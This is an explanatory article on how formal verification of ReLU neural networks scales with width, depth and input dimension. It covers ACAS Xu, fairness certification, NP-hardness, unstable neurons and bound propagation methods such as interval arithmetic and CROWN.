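# How formal neural network verification scales with network size: fixed partitions and adaptive refinement compared

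## What a verifier proves and how its scaling is measured

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish this, because each test covers one input and the set usually contains infinitely many. A program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. Verifiers work well on small networks, but as networks grow wider and deeper, verifiers take longer and more often end without an answer. Two strategies for handling this growth split the problem into pieces. Fixed partitioning chooses the pieces in advance, while adaptive refinement starts with the whole problem and splits it only where the proof fails.

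### Networks, regions and properties

A feedforward network computes in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The activation function most studied in verification is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Hidden layer i computes the values V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i holds the layer's weights and B_i its biases. Verification takes place after training and treats the weights and biases as constants. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, depth is the number of layers, and the parameter count is the total number of weights and biases.

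The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 MB, to replace it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a verifier of the same name on the prototype networks, and later work has continued to use them. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle towards it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks runs. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons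 in six hidden layers of fifty, which gives 300 + 12,750 + 255 = 13,305 parameters.

A region is the set of inputs over which a property must hold, usually a box with one interval per input. The property is a condition on the outputs. A query consists of one network, one region, one property and a time limit. For example, in the first ACAS Xu property, the region contains every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and the property requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed threshold.

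The claim to be verified is that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X, where f is the network, X is the region and ψ is the property. Verifiers usually search for an x in X that violates ψ (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). A verifier proves the property by showing that no such input exists, and any violating input it finds is a counterexample. Published tables label a proof UNSAT and a counterexample SAT because the labels refer to the search for a violation.

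### Proved, counterexample, undecided

The third possible outcome is that the verifier gives no answer, because it runs out of time or memory or finishes its analysis without settling the question. The ACAS Xu experiments of Katz and colleagues produced all three outcomes. Reluplex proved the first property on 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. On another property it found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. A third property, that one particular network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, stayed undecided. The researchers attributed this to the large input region and to that network.

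A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. They compute guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over the whole input region and prove the property if those bounds satisfy it. Otherwise, either the property is false or the bounds are too loose, and the method cannot determine which. A complete verifier keeps searching, but the problem is NP-complete, and the search can take exponential time in the worst case. Under a time limit, a complete verifier can therefore leave queries undecided too.

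Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can undermine a verifier's soundness in practice. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their measures against rounding error raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another because the hardware rounded differently.

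### A small box or the whole domain

Local robustness is the property that researchers study most. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified input x if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. For an ACAS Xu network, this means that the same advisory has the lowest score for all of these inputs.

Running time depends heavily on the size of the box, even for the same network. Katz and colleagues checked five inputs of one ACAS Xu network at five values of δ. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at δ = 0.1. For another, running time did not rise steadily with δ. Reluplex found counterexamples within four minutes at each of the three largest values but took about ten minutes to prove robustness at δ = 0.025. A running time for a network of a given size is therefore hard to interpret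 without knowing the region.

The named ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the input domain, not just a small box around one point. Some properties, such as individual fairness, cover all of it. Individual fairness requires that any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or age, receive the same decision. Biswas and Rajan (2022) point out in *Fairify* that a verifier for this property has to compare two runs of the network, which doubles the input variables and requires two copies of the network in the encoding. A local robustness query with its box enlarged to fill the domain can't replace this comparison, because it would require everyone to receive the same decision, and such a network would be useless (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024, *FairQuant*).

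When the input regions differ, parameter counts are a poor guide to how well verifiers scale. The benchmarks described by Kaulen and colleagues include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which some queries change only a single pixel. They also include control networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, whose properties must hold everywhere in the state space. A verifier's success on the single-pixel queries doesn't show that it can cover a whole domain, even for a network tens of thousands of times smaller.

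### Dividing beforehand and dividing on demand

Dividing the input into smaller regions helps because guaranteed limits on the outputs are usually tighter over a smaller region, and fewer neurons can switch between off and on inside it.

A fixed partition divides the region before the verifier analyses any part of it. In Biswas and Rajan's Fairify tool, the user sets a maximum length for the range of any input attribute. The tool splits every range that exceeds this maximum and combines the resulting intervals across attributes, which gave 510, 201 and 16,000 pieces on the three datasets tested. The verifier can treat each piece as a separate query. For fairness, *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) justifies this formally by showing that the property holds on the domain exactly when it holds on each piece, provided that every piece contains all values of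 the protected attribute.

Adaptive input splitting starts by analysing the whole input region as one piece. FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, splits a piece in two only if the analysis is inconclusive, then repeats the process on each half until the result is conclusive or a stopping rule applies. The final pieces are therefore smaller where the network is harder to analyse.

Fixed partitioning and adaptive refinement can both divide the input, although papers often present them as "partitioning" against "refinement". A fixed partition is set before the analysis and uses one grid throughout, while adaptive refinement responds to the analysis and divides the input only around the failures. Some refinement methods leave the input whole and instead split on the state of individual neurons, or restore detail to a simplified network. Anyone comparing two tools should first ask what each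 one divides and when.

### Time, memory and two kinds of coverage

Four quantities commonly appear on the vertical axis when someone plots a verifier's performance against network size.

Running time is the most familiar measure, but the treatment of timeouts can badly distort it. Katz and colleagues' 41 Reluplex proofs of the first ACAS Xu property took 394,517 seconds in total, or about two hours and forty minutes per network. That average excludes the four networks on which Reluplex timed out. On larger networks, the average time for finished queries may even fall if only the easy ones finish. Time limits also vary widely between studies. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu queries, some of which had originally taken days.

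Memory sets a harder limit. Bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer, usually keeps the network's weights and its own working matrices on a single graphics processor. For d layers of width h and C working matrices in memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak at about (d + C)h² stored numbers, ignoring several overheads, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the requirement. They measured a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons that needed about 4 GB for its first weight matrix and 26.8 GB at the peak, with 2,048 inputs in the batch. By comparison, an ACAS Xu network occupies about 53 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter. A run can also end for lack of memory before any proof has started. When Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on a machine with 4 GB, it ran out of memory on networks of 4,000 and 10,000 neurons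 before it had verified one piece.

The other two quantities are shares, and authors may call either one "coverage". The solved share is the proportion of queries that the verifier decides within the time limit, by proof or by counterexample. The certified share is the proportion of the input domain on which the verifier has proved the property.

Suppose a domain is cut into ten equal pieces, and the verifier proves the property on one piece and finds a counterexample in each of the other nine. It has answered every query, so the solved share is 100%, but the certified share is only 10%. The certified share can also exceed the solved share. If one piece fills 90% of the domain and ten small pieces share the rest, a verifier that proves the large piece and times out on the others has a solved share of 1 in 11 and a certified share of 90%.

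Real results show the same gap. Biswas and Rajan's coverage figures correspond to the solved share, counted over pieces. Three of their networks reach 100% coverage: one trained on bank-marketing data (BM6) and two on German credit data (GC3 and GC4). The certified shares below are calculated from the same counts, assuming the pieces are equal in size.

| Network | Pieces | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved share | Certified share |
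|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 | 510 | 354 | 156 | 100% | 69.4% |
| GC3 | 201 | 6 | 195 | 100% | 3.0% |
| GC4 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 100% | 99.0% |

Fairify stops examining a piece once it finds a counterexample, so the low figure for GC3 does not mean that the network is unfair to 97% of possible applicants. Kim and colleagues repeated the Fairify run on this network with age as the protected attribute, in a domain of more than 435 trillion possible individuals. The run found 194 counterexamples, proved 6 pieces fair and left one undecided. FairQuant then proved the network fair on 58.44% of the same domain, and most of that fair part lay inside pieces where Fairify had stopped at a counterexample.

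The solved share also depends on what counts as one query. If each network counts as a single query over its whole domain, Biswas and Rajan settled 19 of 25 within thirty minutes each, all by finding counterexamples to fairness. When they doubled the time limits and used smaller pieces, they settled three of the remaining six, again by counterexample, so no network was proved fair over its whole domain. This is a good result for someone looking for defects, but someone who needs a guarantee also needs the certified share, which shows how much of the domain is safe to rely on.

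Kim and colleagues compute that share by adding up the sizes of the proved pieces and dividing by the size of the domain. They keep a separate total for pieces on which every input violates the property, and count everything else as undecided. Because the underlying analysis is sound, the certified share is a lower bound on the true proportion of fair inputs, and further splitting can raise it. They weight every possible input equally, though the method also accepts an uneven distribution. The German credit dataset contains 1,000 people, while the domain contains 435 trillion combinations, so certifying 58% of the domain does not mean that 58% of actual applicants are covered.

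## Which kinds of network size make verification hard

When a verifier splits a query into cases, its running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. More parameters and neurons make each case slower and use more memory. The number of cases depends mainly on how many neurons can switch between off and on within the input region being verified, how many layers those neurons occupy, and how many inputs vary. Parameter count, neuron count, depth and input dimension are known before a run, but counting the neurons that can switch takes a quick calculation because it depends on the region as well as the network.

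These quantities can change independently. One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses the same design for several image datasets: seven hidden layers of 250 ReLU neurons, or 1,750 hidden neurons in total. The version for handwritten digits has 784 inputs and about 575,000 parameters, while the version for small colour photographs has 3,072 inputs and about 1.1 million parameters. The extra parameters are all weights connecting the inputs to the first hidden layer.

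### Why ReLU neurons make the problem hard

Without activation functions, a network of any size computes only weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. Verification is then a linear program, a problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, which computers can solve in polynomial time, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out. A network with ReLU neurons follows a different linear formula for each combination of neurons that are on and off. Fixing every neuron's state makes verification a linear program again, but N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations, too many to check one by one, as Swisa and Katz (2025) note in *Learning to Split*.

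Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a claimed counterexample is easy to check, since a linear program can confirm it quickly given its on-off pattern, but the search is at least as hard as any other problem in NP, including 3-SAT. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

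The hardness proof turns a formula into a network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark based on this idea, called SAT ReLU. One way to build such a network is to make each variable an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "a or b or not c", a neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which equals 1 if all three conditions fail and 0 if at least one holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these clause neurons, so it equals 1 only when every clause holds.

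Inputs can also take fractional values, which have no meaning in the formula. Two more neurons per variable rule these out by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output sums these values. The formula can therefore be satisfied exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always decide such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does. The networks can be small, since a formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 hidden neurons in one layer.

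Later proofs showed that verification is hard even for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and simple specifications. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that Katz and colleagues' result for one hidden layer required more outputs than inputs, and removes that condition. Verification remains hard with one hidden layer, one output and one threshold on that output, for any region that contains an open set, however small. So restricting depth or the number of outputs does not make the general problem easy.

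### Counting linear pieces when there are few inputs

Most of the 2^N patterns cannot occur when the network has few inputs. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches where its weighted sum equals zero. With two inputs, these points form a straight line, so n neurons produce n lines across the plane. The network follows one linear formula within each region between the lines.

The pieces can be counted by adding the lines one at a time. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones at up to k − 1 points, which cut it into k segments, and each segment splits an existing piece in two. The k-th line therefore adds at most k pieces, and n lines produce at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. With d inputs the lines become hyperplanes, and the same argument gives a maximum of

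C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons from n.

| Inputs that vary | Pieces with 50 neurons | Pieces with 100 neurons | Increase from doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 101 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1,276 | 5,051 | 4 times |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 79,375,496 | 33 times |
| 10 | 13,432,735,556 | about 19.4 trillion | 1,445 times |

By comparison, 50 neurons have 2^50 on-off patterns, or about 1.1 × 10^15. A verifier could quickly solve a linear program for each of the 1,276 pieces that arise with two inputs, but with ten inputs there would be more than 13 billion pieces. For a fixed number of inputs d, the count grows roughly as n^d, where n is the number of neurons, so the effect of widening a network depends heavily on the input dimension.

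Each added layer can multiply the number of pieces, because its neurons can cut every piece made by the layers before it. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, has at most 2,369,936^6 pieces, or about 1.8 × 10^38. Its 300 neurons have about 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns. The low input dimension rules out nearly all of these patterns, but far too many remain to list.

Listing the pieces of a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons each takes time that grows roughly as n^(kd), which is polynomial in the width n if k and d are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time. It also proves that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers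 can grow, so having few inputs guarantees an efficient method only when the network is also shallow.

### What the worst case predicts

These results rule out a sound and complete verifier that runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network, unless P = NP. A claim that a complete method scales must therefore depend on a restriction, such as a particular type of network, a small region or a limited number of inputs.

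The theory doesn't predict how long a particular trained network will take to verify. An ACAS Xu network has 2^300 on-off patterns, yet the best method tested in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) decided 98.4% of 188 queries with a limit of one hour each. A method can use bounds to settle whole groups of patterns at once, and a worst-case proof only requires that some networks are hard for every method.

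*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a technical report by Soltanalian (2026), shows that adding a little random noise to a hard network's weights isn't guaranteed to make it easy to verify, so the difficulty doesn't always depend on weights that line up exactly. The proof builds a one-hidden-layer network from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, using four ReLU neurons for each clause. If u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied, the network's largest output is exactly (m − u)/3.

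The proof uses formulas in which either every clause can be satisfied or at least a tenth must fail. Even telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so the gap grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias, whose original values lie between −1 and 1. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 1 in 2,900 for the smallest formulas used, which have 64 clauses. The hard networks therefore stay hard after small random changes. Soltanalian does not claim that training usually produces such networks.

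### Changing one factor at a time

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, built a set of test problems called PCAMNIST to find out what matters in practice. The networks decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Their inputs are principal components, numbers that summarise the image in order of importance, so the researchers could choose how many inputs to use. They changed one factor at a time from a base problem and limited each query to two hours on one processor core.

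The difficulty of verification also depends on the margin, which is unrelated to network size. The margin is how far the property is from changing between true and false. If a property requires an output to stay above zero and the output's lowest value over the region is 1,000, the margin is 1,000. A negative margin means that a counterexample exists.

| Factor | Base value | Values tested | Reported effect |
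|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 5 to 784 | More inputs make the problem harder |
| Neurons per layer | 25 | 10 to 100 | Wider networks take longer |
| Layers | 4 | 2 to 7 | No trend stated |
| Margin | 1,000 | −10,000 to 10,000 | Small margins are much harder, whether the property is true or false |

Nearly all the methods tested followed the same trends, which suggested to Bunel and colleagues that some problems are hard in themselves and not just for a particular solver. The number of hidden neurons stayed the same in the input part of the experiment, so it can't explain the input result. The margin result means that two queries on the same network, with equally large regions, can differ greatly in difficulty.

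The lack of a stated trend for depth is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter. The networks used to test depth had 50 to 175 hidden neurons in total, while those used to test width had 40 to 400, so the depth test covered a narrower range. The set has only 27 problems, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* warns against generalising from it. The researchers also trained a new network for each architecture, so the weights changed along with the factor being tested.

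Beyond a certain point, extra width and extra inputs made verification harder without making the network more accurate, which is useful to know for anyone who can still choose the network. The network classified 95.75% of test images correctly with either 10 or 100 neurons per layer. Raising the number of inputs from 10 to 25 improved accuracy from 96.09% to 98.69%, but using all 784 gave 98.64%.

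A larger example suggests that depth can matter. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested a steering network called DAVE-2, which had 13 layers and 82,669 neurons. The verifier Neurify ran for an average of 20,000 seconds per property and returned no answer. An eight-layer replacement with 74,045 neurons, only 10% fewer, took about 5,000 seconds, a 75% reduction. However, retraining had also changed the replacement's weights, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

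### Unstable neurons

A neuron adds to the number of cases only if it can be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. To check this, a verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input before ReLU is applied. If both bounds are positive, the neuron is always on, and if both are negative, it is always off. In either case, ReLU acts as a linear function over the whole region. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the neuron is called unstable.

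Swisa and Katz give an example network with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is the second minus the first. Before ReLU, the first neuron ranges from −2 to 2 and the second from −2 to 1, so both are unstable. If the region shrinks to x₁ between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5, the ranges become 1.2 to 2 and 0.1 to 1. Both neurons are then always on, so the output is −x₁ − x₂, and verifying the same network over this smaller region needs no splitting.

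With k unstable neurons, a verifier has to check at most 2^k on-off patterns, however many stable neurons the network has. If bounds fixed 280 of an ACAS Xu network's 300 neurons, about a million patterns would remain instead of 10^90. The value of k also depends on the bounding method, because loose bounds can make a neuron look unstable when it never switches.

Stable neurons still add to the running time, since each case has to include the whole network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports times for two versions of an image classifier with the same structure. One linear program took 0.17 seconds with 1,226 ReLU neurons and more than 2 seconds with 4,804. With roughly four times as many neurons, each linear program therefore took more than 11 times as long, not counting any increase in the number of cases.

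The Relusplitter benchmark can separate the effect of unstable neurons from the effect of what a network computes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool takes a network and a property and deliberately makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function. Whether the property holds does not change, but verifying it becomes harder. The input dimension and the margin also stay the same, so neither can explain the added difficulty.

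### Training networks to be easier to verify

If unstable neurons make verification slow, training can try to avoid them by penalizing neurons whose bounds have opposite signs. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to have more zero weights and more ReLU neurons that stay off or on throughout the region. Sparser weights alone made some previously intractable queries tractable. Improving stability then made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

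This supports counting unstable neurons as well as total neurons, since two networks of similar size can take very different amounts of time to verify. However, the unstable count does not fully measure difficulty, because sparsity produced a large gain before the researchers improved stability.

Standard test sets have since come to include networks trained for verification. The seven-layer benchmark in the 2025 competition contains some networks trained in the ordinary way, some trained with interval bounds, and some trained by passing whole sets of inputs through the network. Kaulen and colleagues report that its designers combined these training methods with short time limits to encourage fast verification. One of the competition's two vision transformers was trained with a milder version of this approach, which adds a small penalty based on interval bounds.

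A scaling claim is therefore hard to judge without knowing how the networks were trained. A verifier that handles 1,750 neurons in a network trained for tight bounds may fail on an ordinarily trained network of the same shape.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Parameter count and input dimension are only loosely related in the 2025 competition's benchmarks. The table lists a selection of these benchmarks, with effective input dimensions from Kaulen and colleagues.

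| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Effective inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CORA | Image classification | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 |
| Collins Aerospace | Not stated | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
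| TLL Verify Bench | Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| cGAN | Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest two-level lattice networks have nearly 900 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but only two inputs. Their structure is also much simpler than one would expect from the parameter count. A lattice network takes the smallest value within each of several groups of linear functions, then the largest of those results. The biggest in the benchmark use 64 linear functions. Many of their weights are zero, because the designers packed separate calculations into ordinary fully connected layers so that more tools could read the networks.

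This structure makes verification easier by limiting the number of linear pieces. The ranking of the 64 functions can change only where two of them are equal, which happens along at most 2,016 lines. Those lines divide the plane into at most 2,033,137 pieces, and the network computes a single linear function on each. A single layer of 50 ReLU neurons with five inputs can create more pieces than that. Verifying a 67-million-parameter lattice network is therefore little evidence of how well a tool would handle an ordinary network of that size.

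The vision transformers are difficult for several reasons besides their 3,072 inputs. They contain softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, so counting unstable ReLU neurons measures only part of the difficulty. The designers had already made the two models shallow and narrow, and they classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of images correctly. The designers also removed queries that a simple bounding method could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample. This deliberately left a hard set of queries, so input dimension alone can't explain poor results on them.

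### Estimating difficulty before a run

An estimate of the number of cases starts with the input region and can ignore any input whose interval has zero width. If only a few inputs vary and the network is shallow, the piece formula gives an upper limit on the number of cases. For a deep network or a high-dimensional region, that limit is usually too large to be useful, and the number of unstable neurons found by one pass of bound propagation is a better guide.

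The time per case limits how far splitting can go without good bounds. Fully splitting k unstable neurons creates up to 2^(k+1) − 1 cases, counting the intermediate ones. At 0.17 seconds each, as on the smaller image classifier from 2019, an hour allows about 21,000 cases, enough to split 13 neurons completely. At 2 seconds each, it allows 1,800, enough for nine. Modern tools process many cases at once on graphics processors, but a thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten neurons to either figure. A query with hundreds of unstable neurons can be solved only if the bounds close most cases early.

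How hard a query is depends partly on its margin, which is the lowest value, over the input region, of the quantity that must stay positive. Running the network on many inputs from the region and recording the lowest value found gives an upper bound on the margin. A result just above zero suggests a hard query, but one well above zero may only mean that the samples missed the worst inputs. If any sampled value is negative, that input is a counterexample and the query is already decided.

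## Bounding a whole region in one pass

The fastest way to attempt a proof is to bound the network's outputs over the whole region in one pass through the layers, without splitting the problem into cases. If the bounds are too loose to settle the query, the verifier usually tightens them by splitting. Many splitting methods repeat this kind of pass on every case, so the time a pass takes largely determines the time per case, and the looseness of its bounds determines how many cases remain unsettled.

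### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Each interval can be written as a centre and a radius, as Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) do in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. A layer with weights W and biases b turns centres c and radii r into new centres Wc + b and new radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU then acts on each endpoint separately, so [−3, 5] becomes [0, 5].

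The result is sound but can be much too wide. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a tiny steering network with two inputs, a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property requires the output to stay below 20. The hidden neurons range over [11, 27] and [5, 11], so interval arithmetic puts the output in [0, 22] and the proof fails.

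No input produces 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a layer whose matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, the outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range over [−2, 2], and interval arithmetic computes both ranges exactly. But the outputs can't both equal 2, since that would need x₁ = 2, and in fact half the area of the interval box is unreachable. A second copy of the layer adds and subtracts these outputs, which gives 2x₁ and 2x₂. Their true ranges are still [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] because it includes the unreachable points.

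Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the interval range.

| Layers | True range | Interval range | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] | 2 |
| 4 | [−4, 4] | [−16, 16] | 4 |
| 10 | [−32, 32] | [−1,024, 1,024] | 32 |
| 20 | [−1,024, 1,024] | [−1,048,576, 1,048,576] | 1,024 |

Mao and colleagues prove the general rule for networks of linear layers. The true output radii come from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking the absolute value of each entry. Interval propagation takes the absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel.

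### Keeping formulas instead of numbers

Symbolic bounds avoid this loss by storing each neuron's limits as linear formulas in the network's inputs. In the steering example, the output becomes (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. This proves the property. In the matrix example, the second layer's formulas are 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the ranges are exact at any depth. The range of a linear formula over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its interval gives the larger or smaller result.

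The formulas stay exact through stable ReLU neurons, because ReLU is linear over their input range. Suppose the first layer of the matrix example has a bias of 3 on each neuron and is followed by ReLU. Both neurons then range over [1, 5], so they are always active, and the first output of the next layer is 2x₁ + 6, whose exact range is [4, 8]. Interval arithmetic would give [2, 10].

Symbolic bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons, which have no single linear formula over the region. At such a neuron, Wang and colleagues' tool, ReluVal, uses plain numbers as bounds and drops the neuron's dependence on the inputs. In their tests, symbolic intervals still reduced the overestimation by 85.67% compared with plain intervals.

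### Relaxing an unstable ReLU

Later methods keep a linear formula at unstable neurons too, by enclosing the ReLU curve between straight lines. Let z be the neuron's input before ReLU, with bounds l below zero and u above zero. The best upper line joins the two ends of the curve, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The gap between this line and the curve rises from zero at l to a maximum of −ul/(u − l) at z = 0, then falls back to zero at u. With l = −2 and u = 2 the maximum gap is 1, and with l = −1 and u = 1 it is 0.5. Halving both bounds always halves the maximum gap, which is one reason why splitting a region tightens the result. The maximum gap also depends on how evenly the interval straddles zero. Bounds of −0.1 and 3.9 are as far apart as −2 and 2, but their maximum gap is less than 0.1.

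For the lower limit, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is sound. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the slope vary from neuron to neuron, as does a similar method called DeepPoly. The area between αz and the ReLU curve is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is smallest at α = 1 when u is larger than −l and at α = 0 when u is smaller. In the paper's experiments, adaptive slopes increased the certified radius by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin. CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

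These methods bound an output by working backwards, starting with the output written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. For an upper bound, they replace each neuron whose coefficient is positive with its upper line and each neuron whose coefficient is negative with its lower line. This gives a formula in the neurons' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. The methods repeat the replacement until only the network's inputs remain.

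The two-input network from Swisa and Katz, with output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows what the choice of slope can do. Both neurons are unstable when x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The second has bounds of −2 and 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. The first has a negative coefficient, so its lower line 2αx₁ applies:

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3 − 2αx₁.

With α = 0 this is at most 1, the same as the interval bound. With α = 1 it is at most 7/3, so a poor slope can make the linear bound looser than the interval bound. The best slope, α = 1/6, gives 2/3, which is still above the true maximum of 0.

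α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, repeating the pass as it adjusts them. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, that tool combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU) with a search that splits the problem.

### What a pass costs

In a network with L layers of n neurons each, an interval pass multiplies each n × n weight matrix by a list of n numbers twice, once for the centres and once for the radii. This takes about Ln² multiplications, ignoring the factor of two.

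Backward linear bounds take more computation because the method needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can choose the lines that bound that neuron's activation function. To bound all n neurons in a layer, it carries an n × n table of coefficients back through every earlier layer, using n³ multiplications for each one. Deeper layers have more earlier layers to go back through, which is why Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the running time as quadratic in depth. With separate tables for lower and upper bounds, a network of L layers takes about L²n³ multiplications in total.

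| Neurons per layer | Layers | Interval pass | Full backward linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 million | 100 billion |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40 million | 800 billion |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 million | 400 billion |

For the first network, linear bounds take 10,000 times as many multiplications as interval bounds, but they are still practical. Zhang and colleagues report certifying a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The matrix products involved also run well on GPUs.

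A compromise that takes less computation is to use intervals for the hidden layers and a backward pass only for the final outputs. With ten outputs, the first network in the table would then need about 100 million multiplications. But the bounds on the hidden layers would be looser, so more neurons would count as unstable and their gaps would be wider.

### How width, depth and training affect tightness

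Mao and colleagues define the tightness of intervals as the true width of the output range divided by the width that the intervals give. Tightness is 1 when the intervals are exact and 0.5 when they are twice as wide as the true range.

For two linear layers with random weights, tightness falls as one over the square root of the width between them. This happens because terms with random signs partly cancel, so a sum of n terms typically grows as √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows as n. At a layer width of 500, tightness is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide, and quadrupling the layer width doubles that factor.

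Depth has a much stronger effect. With L layers, tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the two-layer value is about 0.04, so tightness is at most about one in ten million. An interval pass over such a network takes almost no time, but the bounds are too loose to be useful. These formulas describe untrained networks without activation functions and compare average interval widths. Adding ReLU to the two-layer case raises tightness by a factor of only about 1.4 when the layer is wide. Mao and colleagues saw the same trends in untrained convolutional ReLU networks.

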